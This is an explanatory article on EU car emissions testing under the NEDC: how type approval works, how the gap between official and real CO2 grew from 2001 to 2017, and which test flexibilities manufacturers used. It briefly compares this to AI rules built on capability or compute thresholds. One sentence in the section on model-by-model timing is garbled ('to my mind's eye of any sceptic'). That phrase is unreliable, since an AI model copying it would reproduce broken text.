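# Vehicle emissions test cycles as a precedent for firms optimizing to regulatory measures

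## How cars are type-approved and what the official figures decide

A vehicle emissions test cycle is a fixed schedule of speeds that a car follows in a laboratory while instruments measure its exhaust. Governments use these cycles to certify new models, and the results are also used in showrooms, car taxes and climate law. From 1992 the European Union used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which it began to replace in 2017 with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). In the NEDC's later years, the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) increasingly diverged from those in real driving. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), a briefing paper from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reports that official CO2 emissions of new cars fell by almost 31 per cent between 2001 and 2016, while real emissions fell by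 an estimated 9 per cent. Carmakers had become better at the test much faster than at saving fuel. How that happened is relevant to any rule that ties consequences to a measurement, including the rules that governments and companies now write for artificial intelligence (AI).

### From the test track to the official figure

A new car model needs type approval before it can be sold in the EU. Type approval is the official certification that a prototype meets the EU's safety, environmental and production requirements. The manufacturer applies to a national type-approval authority, which accredits testing bodies called technical services. These test the car in their own facilities or, ECA notes, on the carmaker's premises. An approval from one member state is valid in all the others.

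Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions are measured indoors. On the road, wind, slope, surface and temperature all change how much fuel a car burns, so two runs in the same car give different results. *Road load determination of passenger cars* (Kadijk and Ligterink, 2012), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives this as the reason for testing in a laboratory, where conditions stay the same and results for different cars can be compared. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its driven wheels. Because the car stays in place, it has no air to push through and no weight to get moving. The dynamometer therefore has to simulate both kinds of resistance, and someone has to work out how much it should apply.

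The coast-down test measures a car's road load, the force it must overcome at each speed. On a track, a driver warms the car up thoroughly, accelerates to about 130 km/h, shifts into neutral and lets it roll while an instrument logs the speed. A second run in the opposite direction cancels out the effect of wind. The road load is calculated from how quickly the car slows. In Kadijk and Ligterink's worked example, a 1,700 kg car takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h. Its kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) drops from 1.025 to 0.867 megajoules in that time, so air and friction absorb 18.85 kilowatts. From 25 to 15 km/h, the same car takes 35.32 seconds and loses energy at only 0.74 kilowatts. The corresponding forces are roughly 560 newtons at 120 km/h and 130 newtons at 20 km/h, and air drag accounts for most of the difference. Manufacturers commonly run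 these tests themselves, on dedicated tracks. A car that rolls for longer gets a lower road load, which improves its laboratory result.

In the laboratory, engineers fit a curve to the forces measured on the track and program the dynamometer to brake its rollers to match. Flywheels or an electric motor simulate the car's mass in steps. Under UN Regulation No 83, the pollutant rules available on EUR-Lex, any car with a reference mass (the empty car plus 100 kg) above 1,640 kg and up to 1,760 kg is tested as a 1,700 kg car. The load on the rollers must match the road load to within 5 per cent from 40 to 120 km/h, and to within 10 per cent at 20 km/h.

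The test driver follows the NEDC's speed trace, which lasts 1,180 seconds. The first 780 seconds consist of a 195-second urban pattern, driven four times. In each pattern, the car idles for 11 seconds, takes 4 seconds to reach 15 km/h, holds that speed for 8 seconds and stops again. Later in the pattern it reaches 32 km/h, and then 50. The remaining 400 seconds simulate driving outside town. Acceleration there is slow, with 35 seconds allowed for going from 70 to 100 km/h, and the car reaches its top speed of 120 km/h only once, for ten seconds. For manual cars, the regulation also specifies which gears to use. The whole cycle covers about 11 km at an average of some 33 km/h, and the car stands still for 280 seconds, nearly a quarter of the time. The laboratory is kept between 20 and 30 °C, and the car's heating and air conditioning are off. The cycle is the same for every model, and manufacturers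 know it in advance.

Nobody measures the fuel directly. The exhaust flows into a stream of ambient air, the equipment measures the total volume of the mixture and draws off a proportional sample, and the concentrations in that sample give the grams of each gas per kilometre. Fuel use then follows from counting carbon. For petrol, the formula in UN/ECE's *Regulation No 101* (2012), the United Nations rules for CO2 and fuel consumption tests, is:

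FC = (0.118 / D) × (0.848 × HC + 0.429 × CO + 0.273 × CO2)

FC is fuel consumption in litres per 100 km, D is the density of the fuel, and the other three terms are the grams per kilometre of unburnt hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. Each multiplier is the carbon share of that gas's mass; for CO2 it is 12/44, or 0.273. The carbon in the exhaust comes from the fuel, so adding it up gives the amount of fuel burned.

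The manufacturer declares a CO2 figure for the model, and under the UN/ECE rules this becomes the official figure if the measured value exceeds it by no more than 4 per cent. The official figure can therefore be lower than the measured one. If a manufacturer declares 150 g/km and the test measures 156, the official figure is 150. If the test measures 158, the technical service tests the same car again. A second result of 152 brings the average to 155, so the official figure is still 150. If the average of the two tests is still too high, the service runs a third, and the average of all three becomes the official figure. The approval can also extend to sister models with, for example, a different body or gear ratios, if their measured CO2 is no more than 4 per cent above the approved figure.

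The technical service provides an independent check, but manufacturers did much of the work. The Committee on Climate Change, the UK's official climate adviser, wrote in *Vehicle emissions testing* that carmakers carried out most of the NEDC testing and that no official body re-checked the results under real-world conditions. Carmakers also paid testing centres directly, the news site EUbusiness reported during the European Parliament's debate on reform. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed to end these payments, but EUbusiness later reported that the final reform left them in place. In *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*, the campaign group Transport & Environment blames national governments for deleting the proposal and calls the payments a clear conflict of interest. The fees gave testing bodies a commercial reason to keep manufacturers content, though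 they do not show that any particular test was lax.

### A pollution test that also produced a fuel figure

For a conventional petrol or diesel car, Regulation No 101 uses the pollutant test in Regulation No 83 and adds a few conditions, such as the one about air conditioning. The fuel figure was in effect a by-product of that test. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015), a study led by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, states that the NEDC was not developed to measure fuel consumption or CO2 and measures them badly.

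The NEDC was also outdated. Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, a report for the Commission, trace its urban part to 1970, when cars and their use were very different. They also suggest that the fairly close match between official and real fuel use in earlier years may have been more or less accidental. If they are right, the NEDC was a poor gauge of fuel use from the start, and the usual account, in which industry gradually corrupted a sound test, needs adjusting.

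### Why CO2 follows fuel, and NOx does not

A litre of petrol yields nearly the same amount of CO2 whichever engine burns it, because almost all of its carbon ends up as CO2. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) takes the petrol used in official tests to weigh 749.5 grams per litre and to produce 3.039 grams of CO2 per gram of fuel (more than one gram, since the carbon picks up oxygen from the air). That makes 2,278 grams per litre. A car that uses one litre per 100 km therefore emits 22.78 g/km, and in general:

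- Petrol: CO2 in g/km = 22.78 × litres per 100 km
- Diesel: CO2 in g/km = 26.31 × litres per 100 km

Diesel has the higher factor mainly because it is denser. At 6 litres per 100 km, a petrol car emits about 137 g/km and a diesel about 158. The factors vary slightly with the fuel blend and the method. Ligterink and colleagues, for example, used 23.7 for petrol and 26.5 for diesel, which they fitted to approval results from earlier years. Fuel and CO2 figures are still effectively the same measurement in different units.

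The same test also measures nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when fuel burns in air. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, harms health and the environment. A car's NOx emissions depend on how the engine burns its fuel and on the equipment that cleans the exhaust, such as a catalyst system that uses urea. Engineers can therefore cut NOx sharply without a matching cut in fuel use, which is impossible with CO2. To be approved, each diesel model had to stay under a fixed NOx limit in the test, 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6. There is no such limit on the CO2 of an individual model. A car that uses a lot of fuel can still be approved, and its CO2 figure counts towards the manufacturer's average.

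### The gap

The distance between official and real fuel use has a standard definition, which works equally for litres and for grams of CO2:

gap (%) = (real − official) / official × 100

The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) supplies an example, from petrol cars that had taken the newer WLTP test and were new in 2021:

- Official average 145.3 g/km, real average 179.8 g/km
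- Gap = (179.8 − 145.3) / 145.3 × 100 = 23.7 per cent

The gap between the real and official figures is expressed as a percentage of the official figure, so a gap of 25 per cent means that the official figure is 20 per cent below the real one. The size of the gap also depends on the method of averaging. The European Commission compares the average real value with the average official value, rather than averaging the gaps of individual cars.

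A constant gap between official and real emissions would do fairly little damage to policy. If real emissions were always 10 per cent above official ones, a 20 per cent cut in the official figure would still be a 20 per cent cut on the road. For that reason, Ligterink and colleagues expect the two reductions only to follow similar trends, not to be identical. A widening gap does more damage. If the official figure falls from 100 to 80 while the gap grows from 10 to 30 per cent, real emissions fall only from 110 to 104, or about 5 per cent.

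### What came to depend on the figure

The official CO2 value was a by-product of a pollution test, but EU countries put it on the labels that tell buyers how economical a car is. Several of them also based car taxes and purchase incentives on it, so a difference of a few grams per kilometre could change what a car cost to buy or run.

The largest addition came in 2009, when the EU replaced the car industry's voluntary commitments with mandatory targets for the average CO2 emissions of new cars: 130 g/km for 2015 and 95 g/km for 2020/21. By the conversion factors above, 130 g/km is about 5.7 litres of petrol or 4.9 litres of diesel per 100 km, and 95 g/km is about 4.2 litres of petrol or 3.6 litres of diesel. Each manufacturer's target applies to its whole range and is adjusted for the average mass of its models, so it can sell cars that emit far more than the target if it sells enough that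 emit less. Manufacturers that miss their targets must pay fines.

The European Commission confirms that the official values decide whether a manufacturer complies, and under the NEDC the calculation used no on-road measurements. The Committee on Climate Change observed that carmakers had little incentive to fit available technology that saves fuel in real driving, because their targets rested on an ineffective test. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

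Some AI rules similarly attach extra duties to a capability threshold (a level of ability shown in tests) or a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training). Both measures stand in for the danger a model might pose, which is harder to observe, and the company that built the model can gain from a lower number. This raises the same question European regulators faced with CO2, whether a measure still tracks what the rule is about once firms have a reason to lower it.

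## How the gap between official and real fuel use grew from 2001 to 2017

During the NEDC years, neither the EU nor any member state ran a large programme to measure how much fuel cars used on the road. Outsiders estimated it from the records they could find. *Discrepancies between type-approval and "real-world" fuel-consumption and CO2 values* (Mock, German and colleagues, 2012) compared the fuel records of 28,218 German drivers, taken from a website, with the official figures for the same models. The gap had grown from about 8 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent. The ICCT, which published that paper, repeated the exercise almost every year. The 2018 edition of *From laboratory to road*, by Tietge and colleagues, used data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries.

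### Fuel logs, fuel cards and road tests

Spritmonitor.de is a free website that started in Germany in 2001. A user registers a car, fills the tank to the top, and then enters the litres bought and the odometer reading at each fuel stop. The site calculates fuel use from these entries. For example, a driver who covers 700 km and then needs 49 litres to refill the tank has used 7 litres per 100 km. For the 2018 edition, Tietge and colleagues used data from the site on about 187,000 German cars, each with at least 1,500 km on record.

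Most of these are private cars whose owners volunteered the data, which could bias the sample in either direction. In the 2015 edition, Tietge and colleagues point out that people who log every tank may care about fuel and drive gently, which would make the gap look too small. Drivers annoyed by a new car's high fuel use also have a reason to sign up, and they would make the gap look too large. The German Mobility Panel, a government survey, can serve as a check because it recruits households to represent the whole population and asks them to keep a fuel log for eight weeks. Its 7,242 usable cars had an average gap of 9 per cent for 2001 and 39 per cent for 2016, compared with 7 and 38 per cent on Spritmonitor.de.

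Two other websites, HonestJohn.co.uk in Britain and Fiches-Auto.fr in France, collect drivers' own figures for their fuel consumption, but these are less precise. Many French users evidently rounded to the nearest half litre, which raised the estimated gap by about 2 percentage points in both early and late years.

Fuel records are better for company cars. Travelcard is a Dutch fuel card that employers give to staff with company cars. The card system records the litres automatically, and the driver enters the odometer reading. The gap is larger for company cars because the employer usually pays for the fuel, which gives the driver little reason to save it, and because these cars spend more time at motorway speeds. The ICCT used similar data from the British fuel card Allstar and the German branch of the leasing company LeasePlan. LeasePlan supplied averages for its entire fleet in a given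 year, including older cars, so its figures lag behind changes in new models.

Motoring magazines and clubs test far fewer cars, but they control the driving. The German magazine *AUTO BILD* drives a fixed 155 km route and keeps to the speed limits. *auto motor und sport*, another German magazine, includes fast motorway driving, hills and extra load, and finds larger gaps. At the Spanish site km77.com, the same journalist has driven every car over the same 500 km route around Madrid. Touring Club Schweiz, a Swiss motoring association, drives about 20 popular models a year for some 3,000 km each. With so few cars, the averages fluctuate from year to year. The Swiss and Spanish testers also get their cars from the manufacturers, who could in principle choose ones with unusually low fuel use.

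The table gives the gaps that Tietge and colleagues report in the 2018 edition for the first and last year of each series.

| Sample | Who drives | First year | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spritmonitor.de (Germany) | mostly private owners | 7% (2001) | 37% |
| German Mobility Panel | representative households | 9% (2001) | 36% |
| HonestJohn.co.uk (UK) | mostly private owners | 11% (2001) | 29% |
| Fiches-Auto.fr (France) | mostly private owners | 10% (2001) | 35% |
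| Travelcard (Netherlands) | company-car drivers | 8% (2005) | 42% |
| *auto motor und sport* (Germany) | professional testers | 21% (2003) | 44% |
| *AUTO BILD* (Germany) | professional testers | 14% (2008) | 32% |
| km77.com (Spain) | one journalist | 37% (2010) | 48% |
| Touring Club Schweiz | professional testers | 0% (1996) | 35% |

The size of the gap differs a good deal between samples, as one would expect from such different drivers. In 2016 km77.com introduced a gentler test with a lower top speed, which cut the gap by 18 points on the 20 cars it tested both ways. (The km77.com figures in the table all come from the old method.) The true gap in a given year therefore depends on which drivers count as typical. The direction of change is much less open to dispute, since the gap rose in every sample.

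### Why a constant bias cannot produce a trend

Suppose that the true average gap is g, and that the drivers in a sample always burn k times as much fuel as average drivers would in the same cars. The sample then gives:

measured gap = k × (1 + g) − 1

If k is 1.05, a true gap of 8 per cent is measured as 13 per cent, and a true gap of 39 per cent as 46. The gap is overstated in both years, and the rise is slightly overstated, at about 33 points instead of 31. But as long as k is constant, the measured gap changes only if g does. For the measured gap to rise from 8 to 39 per cent with no change in g, k would have to grow by a factor of 1.39 / 1.08, or 1.29. This means the fuel use of the people in the samples, relative to everyone else's, would have had to rise by 29 per cent in sixteen years.

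The bias of a volunteer sample may change over time. Spritmonitor.de grew from nothing to about 500,000 users, and its early enthusiasts may not have been typical drivers. But a change large enough to explain the growing gap is implausible, because the samples have different biases. The biases in data from Dutch company drivers, randomly recruited German households and a Spanish journalist would all have had to change in the same direction at roughly the same time.

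### From 8 per cent to about 40

Tietge and colleagues estimated the gap for Europe by averaging the private-car and company-car samples separately and weighting the two averages equally, on the assumption that new cars divide about equally between the two groups. For 2017 the private-car average was 36 per cent and the company-car average 42 per cent, which gives a combined gap of 39 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2001. The estimates change slightly between editions as samples are added or dropped. ICCT (2017) put the gap at 9 per cent for 2001 and 42 per cent for 2016, the latter virtually unchanged from the previous edition's estimate for 2015. In both sets of figures, the gap more than quadrupled and then stopped growing after 2015.

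Some of the rise in this average comes from a change in the data sources. None of the company-car samples goes back further than 2005, so the 2001 estimate relies on the other sources, while company cars make up half of the 2017 estimate. The effect is small, since the gap for private cars alone rose from about 8 to 36 per cent.

Ligterink and colleagues report that the gap among drivers using Travelcard, a Dutch fuel card, had typically been 10 to 15 per cent since the first reports in the 1990s. In 2008 the average car used about 12 per cent more fuel than in its official test. By 2014 it used about 40 per cent more. These figures cover all cars refuelling at a given date, which were two years old on average, so Ligterink and colleagues think the gap for new cars may have started to widen in 2006. That would be before the EU adopted mandatory CO2 targets in 2009, although the gap on Spritmonitor.de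 grew rapidly between 2009 and 2015, the year of the first target.

It is less clear why the gap levelled off. Tietge and colleagues suggest that carmakers were under little pressure once they had met the 2015 target, that they may have launched fewer new models before the WLTP arrived, and that they may have run out of ways to lower the NEDC result. Buyers were also turning away from diesels, which have larger gaps. In the Netherlands, the Travelcard gap fell from 46 per cent for cars built in 2015 to 41 or 42 per cent for those built in the next two years, mostly because a tax change reduced the number of new cars with very low official figures and very large gaps.

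These percentages are easier to judge in grams. The official average for new cars in the EU was 170 g/km in 2001 and 119 g/km in 2017. Adding the gap for each year gives:

- 2001: 170 × 1.08 = 184 g/km on the road
- 2017: 119 × 1.39 = 165 g/km on the road

The official figure fell by 51 g/km, or 30 per cent, and the real one by about 18 g/km, or about 10 per cent. Tietge and colleagues make the same calculation using only the Spritmonitor.de gaps, which avoids the problem with the company cars, and find that the real figure fell from 182 to 163 g/km, again about 10 per cent. In their yearly figures, the official average fell by 15 per cent between 2010 and 2017, from 140 to 119 g/km, while the real-world estimate fell by less than 4 per cent, from 169 to 163 g/km.

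In a later ICCT study, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) re-estimated the gap for the NEDC years and got lower figures of 4 per cent in 2001 and about 37 per cent at the 2016 peak. They took their NEDC data only from Spritmonitor.de, so their results should be compared with the earlier ones from that site (7 and 38 per cent), not with the 42 per cent for all sources. The site's data mostly lack company cars. They also left out plug-in hybrids, which often have gaps above 200 per cent. They weighted each model by its registrations, so that a popular car counts for more even if few of its owners keep logs, and set new limits for discarding implausible entries.

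Díaz and colleagues also changed the factors for converting litres into CO2, multiplying litres per 100 km by the European Commission's 22.78 for petrol and 26.31 for diesel. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), an earlier report under the same title, had used 23.4 and 26.8. The change lowers every real-world value for a petrol car by about 2.6 per cent, enough to turn a gap of 7 per cent into one of 4. For NEDC cars registered in 2018, the earlier report gives a gap of 32.7 per cent and the later one 30 per cent, which is about the difference that the factors alone would produce.

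Díaz and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because company cars, which have larger gaps than private cars, typically make up around 60 per cent of new registrations in Europe. Their recalculation lowers the estimated gap throughout the period, but the gap still grows by 33 percentage points, from 4 to 37 per cent instead of from 9 to 42.

### Did drivers or traffic change?

The gap depends on real fuel use as well as the official figure. Perhaps it grew because people drove faster or sat in worse traffic in 2017 than in 2001, and not because the test became less realistic.

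Users of Spritmonitor.de can describe their own driving as economical, balanced or speedy, and ICCT compared the three groups. On average, the gap was 7 points lower for economical drivers than for balanced drivers, and 9 points higher for speedy drivers. Changes in driving style cannot explain the whole rise in the gap. Even if every user had been an economical driver in 2001 and a speedy one in 2016, the gap would have grown by only about 16 points, roughly half of the actual rise. The mix of styles stayed fairly constant, and the gap grew within each group. Because users classified themselves, "speedy" may not have meant quite the same thing in both years. Touring Club Schweiz's road tests do not rely on such descriptions. The club reports that its driver and way of driving have not changed since 1996, and its gap went from zero to 35 per cent.

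The timing for individual models is, to my mind's eye of any sceptic, harder still to explain by driving habits.

Tietge and colleagues followed the best-selling models year by year and found that a model's gap tends to jump when a new generation or major facelift arrives, then stays level until the next one. The gap for the VW Passat jumped after its 2010 facelift and again with the new generation of 2014. The gaps for the Opel Astra and VW Golf rose steeply after facelifts in 2008 and 2009, while the gap for the Škoda Octavia, a similar car on the same German roads, lagged behind until a new generation came out in 2013. Worsening traffic cannot explain this difference in timing, because it would have affected Golf and Octavia drivers at the same time. A redesign, however, changes both the car and its official figure, because the new version needs a new type-approval test.

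The Dutch data also make it unlikely that traffic caused the gap to grow. Ligterink and colleagues describe the Travelcard drivers as a fairly constant group whose car use changed little, and they rule out the weather because it hardly changed either. Records of this kind can reveal changes in traffic. TNO (2023) followed a fixed group of vehicles and found that their CO2 emissions dropped around 2020, probably because the Netherlands had lowered its motorway speed limit. However, ICCT allows that higher speed limits or more powerful cars could have contributed somewhat to the gap across Europe.

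If the difference between real and official figures had stayed at 12 g/km, the gap would still have grown as a percentage because the official figures fell. ICCT calls it a common misconception that this explains the increase, since the difference itself grew from 12 g/km in 2001 to 49 g/km in 2016. Measured against the official values of 2001, the gap would still have risen from 7 to 29 per cent, instead of to 40. The fall in official values therefore accounts for about a third of the rise in percentage points, and the other two thirds need a different explanation.

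Biofuels inflate the gap because petrol with ethanol and diesel with biodiesel contain less energy per litre, so drivers need more litres. But the fuels for official tests now include common blends too, so this mainly affects older cars. ICCT concludes that, if anything, its estimates understate the growth.

The remaining explanations are changes in the cars and in how they were tested. Some of the gap's growth came from equipment such as air conditioning, which became nearly universal but is switched off during laboratory tests. Most studies attribute the larger part to how manufacturers prepared and tested their cars.

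### What the gap cost

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap costs the buyer of a new car about €400 a year, assuming 15,000 km of driving and fuel at €1.30 a litre. Official consumption averaged 5.1 litres per 100 km in 2017, and real consumption was 39 per cent, or about 2 litres, higher. Over a year's driving, that adds about 300 litres. The €400 includes the part of the gap that already existed in 2001. The growth of 31 percentage points since then accounts for a little over €300 of it.

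*Carmakers have cheated European drivers to the tune of 150bn euros*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, estimates the extra fuel bill since 2000 at €150 billion, including €5.5 billion for German drivers in a single year. According to Agence Europe's *dieselgate te claims automobile manufacturers have cost consumers nearly eur150 billion*, the estimate uses a constant gap as its baseline, and keeping the gap constant would also have avoided 264 million tonnes of CO2. That is a fairer baseline than a gap of zero, but it still assumes that with an honest test carmakers would have achieved the same official figures by building cars that really used less fuel, at no extra cost to buyers.

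Governments that taxed cars by their official CO2 lost revenue. Runkel, Mahler and Ludewig (2018), in *Loss of revenues in passenger car taxation due to incorrect CO2 values*, studied eleven EU countries for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. According to Greens/EFA, more realistic values would have raised over €10 billion more in registration and ownership taxes in 2016. Germany's share was €1.2 billion, or 13 per cent of its motor vehicle tax revenue, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany lost 1.2 billion euros in motor vehicle taxes* (2018). Governments might have set different tax rates if they had known the real figures, so these sums are better read as the size of the error in the tax base than as revenue they would certainly have collected.

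The Netherlands gave large tax reductions to people whose company cars had low official CO2 figures, and many drivers chose their cars accordingly. In every year of the Travelcard data, the cars with the lowest official figures had the largest gaps, so the biggest tax reductions went to the cars whose figures were least reliable.

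## How manufacturers lowered the NEDC figure

An official CO2 figure was based on two tests, one on a track and one on rollers, and manufacturers could lower it in both. They could also design the car around the cycle. Many of their methods relied on test flexibilities, which are tolerances or unspecified details in the procedure that allow a lower result within the rules. Most methods lowered the figure by only a few per cent each, but manufacturers were free to combine many of them.

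### On the test track

Engineers express the result of a coast-down test, the road load, as an equation:

F = a + bv + cv²

F is the force in newtons and v is the speed in km/h. The constant a is mostly the rolling resistance of tyres, bearings and brakes, which is much the same at any speed. The last term is mostly air drag, which grows with the square of the speed, and b covers the part of rolling resistance that rises with speed. For their 1,700 kg example car, Kadijk and Ligterink calculate a = 114.22, b = 0.3861 and c = 0.0281, which gives:

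- At 120 km/h: 114.22 + 46.33 + 404.64 = 565 newtons
- At 20 km/h: 114.22 + 7.72 + 11.24 = 133 newtons

(They print the first total as 563, a small slip in the addition.)

If careful preparation takes 30 newtons off a, the force on the example car falls by 5 per cent at 120 km/h and by 23 per cent at 20 km/h. The car needs 30 kilojoules less per kilometre at either speed, but this is a larger share of the total at low speed, where each kilometre takes much less energy. The reduction therefore has a large effect on a slow cycle like the NEDC. At the average speeds that Ligterink and colleagues give for the cycle, the car faces a mean force of about 270 newtons, so removing 30 newtons cuts it by 11 per cent. Kadijk and Ligterink estimate that 100 newtons of extra resistance adds about 17 g/km, so a cut of 30 newtons would take about 5 g/km off the official figure. If the cut came from tyres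 or settings that only the test car had, buyers' cars would use no less fuel.

Manufacturers could lower the NEDC figure through the choice and pressure of the test car's tyres. Ligterink, van Mensch and Cuelenaere (2016) point out in *NEDC – WLTP comparative testing*, a TNO study of 14 cars, that the rules did not require the test car to have the same tyres as the cars in the showroom. Hard tyres with little tread have less rolling resistance, and higher pressure reduces it further. The official record for one 2008 saloon in Kadijk and Ligterink's sample lists tyres inflated to 310 kilopascals, while the car they tested ran at 230, the pressure recommended to its owner. For two 2012 cars of another make, the manufacturer had used a low-resistance tyre, Michelin's Energy Saver, but the cars the researchers received had other tyres.

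The wheels of most cars slightly point inwards and lean, which improves handling but adds rolling resistance. If the specification allows a range of angles, a test team can set the wheels as close to parallel as the range permits. Ligterink, van Mensch and colleagues (2015) found that this can have a significant effect in *Correction algorithms for WLTP chassis dynamometer and coast-down testing*, a study of the tolerances in the draft WLTP. Kadijk and Ligterink list other possibilities, including freer wheel bearings, brakes that barely touch, special lubricants and a polished body. Ligterink and colleagues' analysis of the gap also lists removing the spare wheel and taping over the seams around the doors.

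Manufacturers ran most coast-downs in summer temperatures of 25 to 35 °C. Warm air is thinner, so air drag falls by 11 per cent between 0 and 30 °C, which Ligterink and colleagues equate to about 7 g/km. The rules required testers to correct the result to 20 °C, which removed some of the advantage of a hot day, but 20 °C is still warmer than average European driving conditions.

A smooth test track also lowers rolling resistance. In the tolerance study, Ligterink and colleagues put the average texture depth of European roads at about 1.5 mm and proposed a correction for any test track below 1 mm. The correction would add 2 per cent to the measured rolling resistance for every 0.1 mm below 1 mm, or 10 per cent for a 0.5 mm surface. The NEDC rules had no such correction, and some test track operators advertised their tracks' low rolling resistance to customers.

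The largest loophole that Kadijk and Ligterink found was in the rules on slope. The regulation allowed a constant slope of up to 1.5 per cent and required runs in two opposite directions, but it did not require one of them to go uphill. On a track with a rise in the middle, a car could roll downhill at the end of both runs, when it is moving slowly and a constant push has the most effect. A 1.5 per cent slope pushes a 1,500 kg car with a force of 221 newtons (1,500 × 9.81 × 0.015). That is nearly twice the example car's entire value of a, and Kadijk and Ligterink put the effect at about 37 g/km. They do not claim that any manufacturer went this far. The differences they measured were smaller, and they could not obtain the slopes of some test tracks because those figures are confidential.

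Weight affects both the coast-down and the test on rollers, which simulate it in steps. A car with a reference mass of 1,530 kg counted as 1,470 kg, and one of 1,531 kg as 1,590 kg. Taking out one kilogram could therefore remove 120 kg from the simulated mass, which would lower the test figure by about 2 g/km according to the conversion in the 14-car study. When Ligterink and colleagues tried to match the 800 kg of an official Smart test car, they had to take out the passenger seat. Even then, their road load was much higher than the manufacturer's, although a slightly damp track may have affected the result.

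### On the rollers

A laboratory with precise equipment could aim for the low end of the 5 per cent tolerance on the rollers' load. Ligterink and colleagues estimate in the tolerance study that an inaccurate load setting can change CO2 emissions by up to 3 per cent. Their estimates are for the draft WLTP, so they give only a rough idea of how much similar tolerances affected NEDC results.

A simpler method was to start the test with a full battery. The alternator uses engine power to recharge the battery, which burns fuel. If technicians charge the battery from the mains before the test, the car can run its electrical systems on energy that produces no exhaust emissions during the test. The 14-car study describes this as common practice under the NEDC. According to the gap analysis by Ligterink and colleagues, a modern engine needs at least 200 watts of electricity, or 0.066 kilowatt-hours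 over the 1,180 seconds of the cycle. At their rate of 750 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for a diesel, supplying all of it from the battery would save about 4.5 g/km, before counting losses in the alternator. The tolerance study gives a lower figure of up to 3 per cent.

Before the test, the car stands in the laboratory until its engine reaches room temperature. A cold engine burns extra fuel, and on a cycle of only 11 km the cold start adds over 7 g/km to the NEDC figure. In the tolerance study, each degree of extra warmth at the start lowered the figure by about 0.18 per cent. At that rate, starting at 30 °C instead of 20 °C, the two ends of the permitted range, would lower it by nearly 2 per cent.

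Driving technique offered only a small gain on the NEDC. Drivers may deviate slightly from the speed trace, so a skilled driver or a robot can round off its corners and brake less. But the cycle consists of straight lines and gentle accelerations, which leave little to smooth. Ligterink and colleagues estimate that such driving could avoid about 3 per cent of the braking losses on the NEDC, compared with 13 per cent on the WLTP.

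The car's own settings could matter much more. In the 14-car study, Ligterink and colleagues tested a BMW 320d that emitted 112 g/km with its automatic gearbox in eco mode and 149 g/km in sport mode. Both runs used the WLTP cycle, and the load in the eco run was slightly outside the permitted range, so the figures do not apply directly to an NEDC approval. But they suggest how much a manufacturer could gain by choosing the mode.

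After the test, the manufacturer could still use the 4 per cent tolerance to declare a lower figure than the one measured, which required no engineering.

Ligterink and colleagues conclude from old test results that there is little reason to suspect much tuning of this kind before 2004 to 2007. Between 1996 and 2004, TNO's own NEDC results fell on both sides of the official values, with a spread of about 7 per cent. In later tests, the official values lay at the bottom of the spread, on average 13 g/km below TNO's results. The 14-car study found a larger difference, typically about 20 g/km, even though it used the official weights and road loads. Flexibilities on the test track therefore cannot explain this difference, and the researchers could not trace it to any known flexibility in the laboratory either.

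### In the car itself

Some of the gains came from equipment that buyers also received. A stop-start system switches the engine off when the car stands still, which does save fuel in traffic. But a car on the NEDC stands still for nearly a quarter of the time. In normal driving the share is far below 10 per cent, according to Ligterink and colleagues, who also estimate that an idling diesel car uses about half a litre an hour. On these figures, a system that eliminated all idling would save:

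- On the NEDC, with 280 seconds of idling in 11 km: 0.35 litres per 100 km, or about 9 g/km
- On the road, at an average of 50 km/h and with 10 per cent idling: 0.1 litres per 100 km, or less than 3 g/km

Even the on-road figure is too high. Besides idling less, ordinary drivers are slower than test drivers to put the car into neutral, so the system has fewer chances to act.

For similar reasons, the NEDC also favoured turbocharged engines, variable valves and hybrid drives, which cut engine losses at low load but do less for a car on the motorway. The cycle's low speeds demand little power, so a large part of the fuel goes into keeping the engine turning. For many cars, these losses and the cold start account for almost half of the CO2 on the cycle, and for much less on the road. The cycle also has only five constant speeds and two main rates of acceleration, so engineers had only seven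 operating points to optimise. TNO (2015) expected that, for modern fuel-efficient cars, the CO2 reduction on the road would be only a half to two thirds of the reduction in the official test.

### TNO's experiment with eight cars

To find out how much the preparation of test cars affected the results, Kadijk and Ligterink repeated the official procedure with ordinary cars. They tested six Euro 5 and Euro 6 models from five manufacturers, plus older Euro 4 versions of two of those models. Most came from a rental fleet. One driver ran all the coast-downs, on dry tracks in Belgium and the Netherlands. The tyres were at the pressures recommended to owners, the wheel alignment was in the middle of the specified range, and the researchers replaced any car with too much wear or friction. They compared the road loads they measured with those the manufacturers had used for type approval. The table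 shows the constant a, in newtons.

| Car | Standard | Official | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, petrol saloon, 2008 | Euro 4 | 146 | 196 |
| Model 1, diesel estate, 2012 | Euro 5 | 110 | 213 |
| Model 2, diesel hatchback, 2009 | Euro 4 | 95 | 116 |
| Model 2, diesel hatchback, 2012 | Euro 5 | 80 | 139 |
| Model 3, petrol hatchback, 2009 | Euro 5 | 86 | 123 |
| Model 4, diesel saloon, 2009 | Euro 6 | 157 | 293 |
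| Model 5, diesel people carrier, 2010 | Euro 5 | 74 | 208 |
| Model 6, petrol saloon, 2012 | Euro 5 | 84 | 156 |

The measured value was higher than the official one for every car, and almost three times as high for one. The air-drag coefficient c differed far less. As a result, the total force exceeded the official figure by an average of 61 per cent at 20 km/h but only 18 per cent at 120 km/h. Weighted by the speeds of the NEDC, the realistic road loads were 19 per cent above the official ones for the Euro 4 cars and 37 per cent above for the Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars.

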